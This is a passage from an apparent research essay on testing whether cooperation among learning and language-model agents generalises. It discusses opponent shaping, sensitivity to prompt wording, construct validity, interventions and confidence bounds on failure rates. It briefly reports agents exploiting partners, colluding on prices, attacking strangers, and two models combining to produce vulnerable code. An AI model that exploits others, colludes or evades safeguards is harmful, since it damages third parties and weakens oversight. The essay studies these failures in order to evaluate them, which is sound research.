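- In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents write rules as short programs and vote on them. In the hardest setting, the fishery can't feed all five. Agents readily drafted laws that would remove a member to save the rest, but almost never passed them.

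The last result shows that a written environment can split an action into stages. A gridworld agent removes a rival by firing a beam, whereas these agents proposed a removal and voted on it separately, and they behaved differently at each stage.

### Training a language model on the payoffs

A few researchers train language models on the rewards of a game, which makes the results easier to compare with earlier work on reinforcement learning. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* used a small model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, in a 20-round iterated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Agents had to answer C or D and lost a point for any other answer. An ordinary learner updated its policy after every game, while the shaper updated only after five games and received a running count of past outcomes.

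Two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection and earned 1 point each per round, like most independent learners in this game. Before training, they were evidently ready to cooperate whether or not cooperation was rewarded. When one agent was a shaper, it earned 3.96 points per round and its partner only 0.10. The partner could have secured at least 1 point by always defecting, so it had failed to learn the simplest defense. Perhaps it no longer defected often enough to discover that defecting earned more. The researchers measured these scores after training, and the exploitation might not last if the partner kept learning.

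The choice of letters affected how the model played before training. The researchers searched 325 pairs of letters for pairs that would give opponents different starting tendencies. The table shows the probability that the untrained model would cooperate under each of the three pairs they chose for the prisoner's dilemma.

| Letters for cooperate and defect | First round | After mutual cooperation | After mutual defection |
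|---|---|---|---|
| H and K | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| N and Y | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| I and X | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

With the labels H and K, the model behaves a little like a reciprocator, but with N and Y it cooperates more after mutual defection than after mutual cooperation. These examples are deliberately varied rather than typical, but they show that an experiment with one pair of labels could find reciprocity and an experiment with another pair could find the opposite.

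In the game of Chicken, the letters could determine who won. As a control, the researchers trained two ordinary learners and gave one extra information about past play. When both used S and G, the better-informed agent got its preferred outcome in 80% of runs. When the researchers changed only the other agent's letters, to N and M, the better-informed agent got the worse outcome every time.

Shaping itself was more robust. Shapers earned between 3.95 and 3.99 against opponents with each of the three pairs of letters, and 3.50 when the payoffs appeared in a table. However, the researchers trained a new shaper for each kind of opponent, so the results show that the training method works in several conditions, but not that a trained shaper could influence an opponent it had not trained against.

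Shaping also helped both players in some games. In a Stag Hunt, 90% of ordinary pairs ended up hunting hares, while every pair with a shaper learned to hunt stags. In the prisoner's dilemma, pairs learned to cooperate when the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. The shaper would then earn only 4 by exploiting a cooperative partner, so it no longer had an incentive to do so, though its partner could still gain by exploiting the shaper. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one small model in games with two actions, and that agents able to talk might influence each other quite differently.

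### A wider test or another design choice

Written dilemmas arguably test a wider range of social behavior than gridworlds do. Agents can make promises, organize a strike or propose a law, and researchers can change a rule by rewriting a sentence instead of training agents for another billion steps. Sensitivity to wording isn't necessarily a flaw in these experiments. It is useful to know that a bullet list in the prompt can make GPT-5.2 defect, because deployed agents will receive prompts from many people.

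The opposing view is that the prompt is one more thing the researcher makes by hand, and that its effects are especially hard to predict. A researcher who changes a payoff from 3 to 5 knows how the incentives have changed, but could not have calculated beforehand that writing a persona as a list would cut cooperation by 75 points. On this view, the results of an experiment with a single prompt reflect the wording of the prompt as much as the model's behavior.

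A researcher could decide between these views by varying the story and the payoffs independently. The lake and house stories could each be written with the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma and of a Harmony Game, in several paraphrases. If agents cooperate 40% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 90% in the Harmony Game, whichever story they read, they are responding to the incentives. If the rates are instead 40% at the lake and 90% in the house, whatever the payoffs, they are responding to the story. A researcher could similarly test for recall by calling a game the Prisoner's Dilemma but giving it the payoffs of a Stag Hunt.

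Only some changes in behavior would count against the first view. Ye and colleagues distinguish between conditions that matter to the claim and details that shouldn't. A drop in cooperation when a group grows limits where the finding applies, but a drop when a paragraph becomes a list means the finding depends on how the experiment was built. In an earlier position paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that a study meant only to suggest hypotheses needs modest checks of this kind, one that explains why agents cooperate needs more, and one that guides policy needs the most.

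The evidence so far mostly supports the second view, at least for cooperation rates from a single prompt. More capable models may handle some changes of story better, as GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 did in the lake and house stories. But GPT-5.2, which is newer than both, was among the models most sensitive to the format of their persona.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) comes close to the needed test. It tells models how similar the other player is to them, and varies both the payoffs and the wording. Changing the payoffs had little effect, but models cooperated less when the prompt stressed differences instead of similarities. In one of the payoff tests, however, each player got 3 or 7 extra points if the other cooperated. This raises T and R by the same amount and leaves P and S alone, so greed and fear stay the same and a purely selfish player would also have no reason to choose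 differently.

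## Tests to require before cooperation is said to generalize

Researchers can vary a game's payoffs separately from its story to find out what language models are responding to. The cases so far suggest several other tests. The tests a researcher needs depend on whether the claim is that agents cooperated, that they cooperated because of reciprocity, or that they would cooperate in other environments.

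### The 2022 protocol

Researchers already have a standard for checking that a result isn't a fluke. In 2022, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, surveyed 75 papers on multi-agent learning with a shared reward. A third gave no measure of uncertainty. Reported win rates for the same algorithm on the same StarCraft map also varied widely between papers, even when the game version and training length matched.

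The choice of maps can also change the conclusion. The StarCraft benchmark's developers compared four algorithms on 14 maps and found that QMIX outperformed VDN. When Gorsane and colleagues reanalyzed the same data using only six of the maps, a typical number for published papers, QMIX's advantage disappeared and VDN seemed to learn faster.

Their protocol tells researchers to do the following:

- Train each algorithm ten times independently, by default for 2 million steps.
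- Test the agents on 32 episodes after every 10,000 steps, and test the best policy found during training on 320 episodes.
- Report 95% confidence intervals. When combining tasks, average only the middle half of the scores, so that a few extreme runs don't dominate.
- Remove parts of a new method one at a time to see which of them matter.
- Publish the settings, code and raw data.
- Use the set of maps that the environment's designers specify, and preferably more than one environment.

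Using the protocol from Gorsane and colleagues would make it much clearer whether a behavior occurred. But the protocol covers only agents with a shared reward, as they acknowledge, and it measures success by reward or win rate. A study could follow every step and still report a high score for StarCraft agents that can't see the battle.

### Whether a score measures cooperation

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is named for. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) takes the idea from a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl, who held that test designers have to establish it for any quality that nobody can measure directly. Reciprocity is such a quality, unlike the number of coins an agent collects.

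*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined 445 language model benchmarks with the help of 29 expert reviewers. Most of the benchmark papers defined what they were trying to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Bean and colleagues recommend, among other things, testing separately for unrelated skills that could affect the score.

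*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checks whether benchmarks for the same quality rank models similarly to one another and differently from benchmarks for other qualities. The accuracy rankings from BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure bias, matched those of reasoning benchmarks more closely than those of other bias benchmarks, so BBQ may be measuring reasoning.

A researcher could check a reciprocity score in the same way. If it ranks agents in almost the same order as their speed at collecting coins alone, it probably measures skill. If two reciprocity games rank the same agents in unrelated orders, at least one of them measures something other than reciprocity. The Melting Pot contest had a similar problem because its leading entries did best in scenarios that required no prosocial ability. Tešić and colleagues recommend that future contests label what each scenario requires, avoid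 labels that always occur together, and include enough scenarios for each label.

### Was there a reason to defect?

To check that a game is a dilemma, a researcher can train a new self-interested agent among partners that always cooperate. These partners must not retaliate, because cooperating with partners that do may be more profitable than defecting. If the new agent learns to defect and earns more than a cooperator would in its place, there is a temptation to defect. The researcher also has to check that a group of cooperators earns more than a group of defectors.

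If a game passes the test, agents could have gained by defecting, at least with those partners, though the original agents may never have discovered this. A game can also fail because the new agent learned badly, so a second algorithm or a hand-written defector is worth trying. The check matters because a game may not be the dilemma its designers intended, as turned out to be the case with Externality Mushrooms.

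It also helps to compare the full agent with much simpler ones, such as an agent trained with the same algorithm but without memory, an agent trained to act on the time step alone, and a short script. If any of these scores as well as the full agent, the full agent's score is not evidence of the ability that the simpler agent lacks. In the Coin Game, for instance, an agent without memory scored highest in a test that seemed to require remembering a partner's defections.

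If an agent clearly does better with memory or observation than without it, that ability was useful, but the agent might be using its memory to count time steps rather than to keep track of its partner. Language models also need to be compared with the same model before it was trained on the games, because it may already reciprocate.

### Changing one thing at a time

A record of play can make agents look as if they reciprocate when they don't. Suppose two agents share apples when there are plenty and fight when there are few. Each tends to cooperate when the other does, but only because both are responding to the apple supply. To find out whether they reciprocate, a researcher has to make one agent defect while apples are plentiful and see whether the other still cooperates.

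Three kinds of intervention are useful here:

- Changing the partner's behavior. The researcher runs the same situation twice, forcing the partner to defect in one run and to cooperate in the other. A harmless surprise should serve as a control, because pricing agents that seemed to punish undercutting also cut their prices after a rival raised its own.
- Changing the agent's memory. The researcher takes the agent's internal state from an episode in which its partner defected, and inserts it into an episode in which the partner cooperated. If the agent retaliates, its memory is carrying the information. Erasing the memory is a weaker test, for the same reason as switching off a message channel.
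- Changing messages. The researcher can swap messages or scramble the channel, as Lowe and colleagues did to show that agents were signalling without listening.

A clear effect is good evidence that the agent responds to its partner's behavior, its own memory or the messages, but only for the game and partners tested. The same agent could rely on something else in another game.

Similar interventions can show how well a group copes with faults. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends corrupting intermediate results, delaying replies and making some agents unavailable, then measuring whether the system contains the fault or amplifies it. It also recommends testing the whole system, since agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond,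 Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes two language models that were asked to produce vulnerable code. Each succeeded less than 3% of the time alone, but together they succeeded 43% of the time.

### Finding where the behavior stops

To establish where cooperation occurs, researchers should vary the settings that the designer chose, such as the payoffs and the size of the group, and report the point at which cooperation stops. For example, Commons Harvest collapses with five agents, so "cooperation in groups of up to four" is a more useful finding than "cooperation". If cooperation never stops, the researchers probably tested too narrow a range.

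Such a sweep can train new agents at every setting, which tests whether the learning method produces cooperation there. It can also move trained agents to a new setting without further learning, to test whether their existing behavior carries over. A developer who plans to deploy a particular agent needs evidence from the second test.

Researchers also need to test both familiar and new partners in both familiar and new environments. If they tested only new partners in new environments, they couldn't tell which change had caused a failure. Yet almost all of the more than 700 papers that use Overcooked to study coordination with unfamiliar partners leave the environment unchanged, according to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*.

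The new partners should come from different training methods, not only from different random seeds. For claims about honesty or keeping agreements, some of them must also stand to gain by exploiting the agent. Good results on all four conditions would show that the behavior holds under the changes tested, but would provide little evidence about an entirely different game.

Finally, researchers need to measure what happens to everyone affected, including those outside the cooperating group. They can compare the rewards outsiders get when the agents are present with the rewards outsiders get when other competent players replace the agents. The agents that won the Melting Pot contest attacked strangers and would have done badly on this test.

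Hammond and colleagues treat collusion as a separate failure from conflict and poor coordination. This suggests testing the same agents in two games, one where their cooperation benefits everyone and another where it harms a third party. Agents that cooperate equally well in both fail the second test. Passing doesn't rule out harm to parties whose losses the researchers didn't measure.

### How many environments are enough?

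Suppose agents keep cooperating in all 20 of the new environments that a researcher tries. If they would fail in a proportion p of all such environments, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If agents cooperate in all 20 test environments, the 95% upper confidence limit on their failure rate is 0.139. Agents that fail in about 14% of environments would still pass all 20 tests one time in 20, and agents that fail in 5% of environments would do so 36% of the time.

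Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the same formula for small medical studies in which no patient suffers the side effect of interest. They warn against concluding from such a result that a treatment is harmless. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, calculates that showing a failure rate below 10% takes 29 trials with no failures, showing a rate below 1% takes 299, and showing a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995. If one trial fails, showing a rate below 1% takes 473 trials.

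What counts as a trial depends on the claim being tested. For a claim about new environments, playing 320 episodes in each of 20 environments gives 20 trials, not 6,400. Testing one trained agent in 299 environments supports a claim about that agent, but not about the method that trained it. For a claim about the method, each training run is one trial. Even if all ten runs recommended in the 2022 protocol end in cooperation, the method could still fail in up to 26% of runs.

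This calculation doesn't apply to hand-picked environments, because the formula assumes that every draw has the same probability p of landing on an environment where the agents fail. For example, agents might fail in 300 of a collection's 1,000 environments, all 300 of which have more than four players. A researcher who picks only environments with two to four players would see no failures, whether they pick 20 or 299, although the true rate is 30%.

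The choice of test environments can be biased even if the researcher isn't trying to get a good result. Small groups are faster to simulate, and people tend to choose games in which they expect agents to learn something. Twenty variants of one map may also succeed or fail together, in which case they are closer to one trial than to 20. Bean and colleagues found that only 17% of the benchmarks they reviewed used any random sampling of test items.

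Testing on randomly generated environments solves part of the problem, but the result applies only to environments the generator can produce. The kitchen generator of Jha and colleagues, for example, never changes the recipe. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) found no false signals in a test of 20 components. It reports an upper limit of 0.1391 on the rate of false signals, but says this is no guarantee for classes of component outside the test. In deployment, a hostile partner may also seek out the situations in which an agent fails, so these could occur more often than in a random sample.

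Hand-picked tests are still useful. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that the value of a clean result depends on how differently safe and unsafe systems would perform. Suppose an unsafe system fails an ordinary test 1% of the time and a safe one fails it 0.5% of the time. It takes 458 clean trials to shift the odds tenfold toward the system being safe. If an unsafe system would fail a more searching test 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, a single clean result shifts the odds ninefold.

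So a few partners trained to tempt an agent into defecting could be more informative than hundreds of random ones. But a researcher would first need to know how often those partners succeed against agents that reciprocate and agents that don't. The percentages in Kaur's example are illustrative, and nobody knows the corresponding figures for most social behaviors.

### Rewriting one claim

An invented paper includes the claim "our agents learned to reciprocate", based on training pairs of agents in a gridworld with the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows what the paper could claim as its evidence improved, with each row adding to the ones above it.

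| Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Agents cooperate in 90% of encounters, averaged over ten training runs | Our agents learned to cooperate with their training partners in this game. |
| A new learner earns more by exploiting partners that always cooperate | They did so although an agent could gain by exploiting a partner that doesn't retaliate. |
| Cooperation falls to 20% after a forced defection and recovers when the partner cooperates again, while harmless surprises have no effect | They learned to reciprocate with their training partners in this game. |
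| The same pattern appears with partners from three other training methods | They also reciprocate with these kinds of unfamiliar partner in this game. |
| The pattern appears in all 299 environments drawn at random from a generator, each with a newly drawn partner | With 95% confidence, they fail to reciprocate in fewer than 1% of such pairings of partner and environment. |

The word "learned" needs evidence in every row. If the agents started as language models, the evidence would have to show that they cooperated or reciprocated less before training. The third row is closest to the original sentence, but it adds "with their training partners in this game". Without those words, a reader could easily think the sentence describes what the agents would do anywhere.

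Even the last row doesn't support the claim "our agents will reciprocate when deployed". That claim would require evidence that the generator's environments and partners resemble those in deployment. Hammond and colleagues call for studies of this question, and Reid and colleagues describe a "wide validity gap" between simplified simulations and real use.

### In defense of simple models

Researchers who build small games could fairly object that they never set out to provide what many of these tests require. A simple model is useful because it leaves things out. Weis and colleagues were able to show that a mixed pool of partners matters because they could remove it from a prisoner's dilemma while keeping almost everything else the same. In a realistic economy, removing it would have changed many other things too.

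An existence proof doesn't need to generalize. One game in which self-interested learners cooperate without a special mechanism is enough to disprove the claim that they never can, however unusual the game is. Requiring tests in 299 environments before such a result can be published would slow research down without strengthening the proof.

Gorsane and colleagues note that randomly generated benchmarks may make research less precise, and that fixed environments are sometimes better for small steps toward a new algorithm. A physicist can study frictionless motion without claiming that friction doesn't exist. On the same view, a researcher can study cooperation in a gridworld without claiming that the result applies to self-driving cars, and a reader who applies it to them is making a mistake.

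This is a good defense of simple experiments and of modest conclusions from them. Such experiments can show that agents learn to reciprocate under certain conditions, and sometimes explain how. Somebody still has to check that those conditions hold in deployment before claiming that deployed agents will reciprocate. A mechanism that depends on a mixed pool of training partners will be of little use if a company trains its agents only with copies of themselves. Readers aren't always the ones who overgeneralize, since some papers describe their results as a route to cooperation in general.

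A single example is also more useful as evidence of danger than of safety. If pricing agents collude in one reproducible case, then collusion is possible, which may be reason enough for a regulator to look for it. An example of agents leaving the last apples unpicked likewise shows only that restraint is possible, but a fishery needs restraint nearly every time.

### Cost and stricter proof

Some of these tests take little computing time. Jha and colleagues could simulate and train at 10 million steps per minute on a single graphics processor, so their 3 billion steps of training would take about five hours. At that speed, playing 100 episodes of 400 steps in each of 299 new environments would take just over a minute. Swapping partners and messages also takes little time once the agents are trained.

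Sweeps take much more computation if agents must be retrained for each combination of settings. Five settings with four values each give 1,024 combinations, or 10,240 training runs at ten runs per combination. Changing one setting at a time from a common starting point takes only 160 runs, or about 33 days on one processor at five hours per run. However, this would miss effects that depend on two settings together, such as a large group that exhausts its apples only when they grow slowly. Training one run on each of 160 random combinations may be a better use of the same number of runs.

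Testing with people or large language models costs even more. The people who played Overcooked with the agents in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* earned an average of $19.46 an hour. Reid and colleagues warn that the number of possible states grows very quickly with the number of agents, and that runs must be repeated because results vary by chance. Hammond and colleagues add that companies may need to test their agents together but may be reluctant to share them for commercial reasons.

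It would be unreasonable to require all of these tests in every paper. Medical researchers often, and sensibly, accept weaker evidence in a pilot study than in a large trial. Carter and Woolson explain that a false positive in a pilot usually leads only to another study, whereas one in a late trial may expose many people to an ineffective treatment. A paper that proposes a new learning algorithm is more like a pilot, so the stricter standard is needed only when more depends on the result, as when a company relies on its agents' restraint to protect a shared resource.

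How strict the tests should be depends on what happens if the behavior fails. If a regulator enforces a catch limit, or a person approves every transaction, agents that stop cooperating will do less damage. But two safeguards may fail for the same reason, so developers can't assume that they can multiply the failure rates. If agents break an agreement in at most 14% of cases and a monitor misses at most 1%, the chance of both is at most 0.14% if the failures are independent. Without evidence of independence, *R-BED* allows developers to claim only the smaller of the two limits, 1%.

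If the standard is too high, developers might deploy agents without testing their social behavior at all. Reid and colleagues suggest starting with a few agents that can take only a few actions, and adding complexity as confidence grows. They also raise the possibility of treating an agent like an apprentice, who earns more responsibility through a record of good work, although nobody can hold an AI system accountable as they could an apprentice. A good record may also come too late to help with rare but irreversible failures, such as the collapse of a fish stock. Limiting what the agents can do would be safer in such cases than relying on their cooperation.
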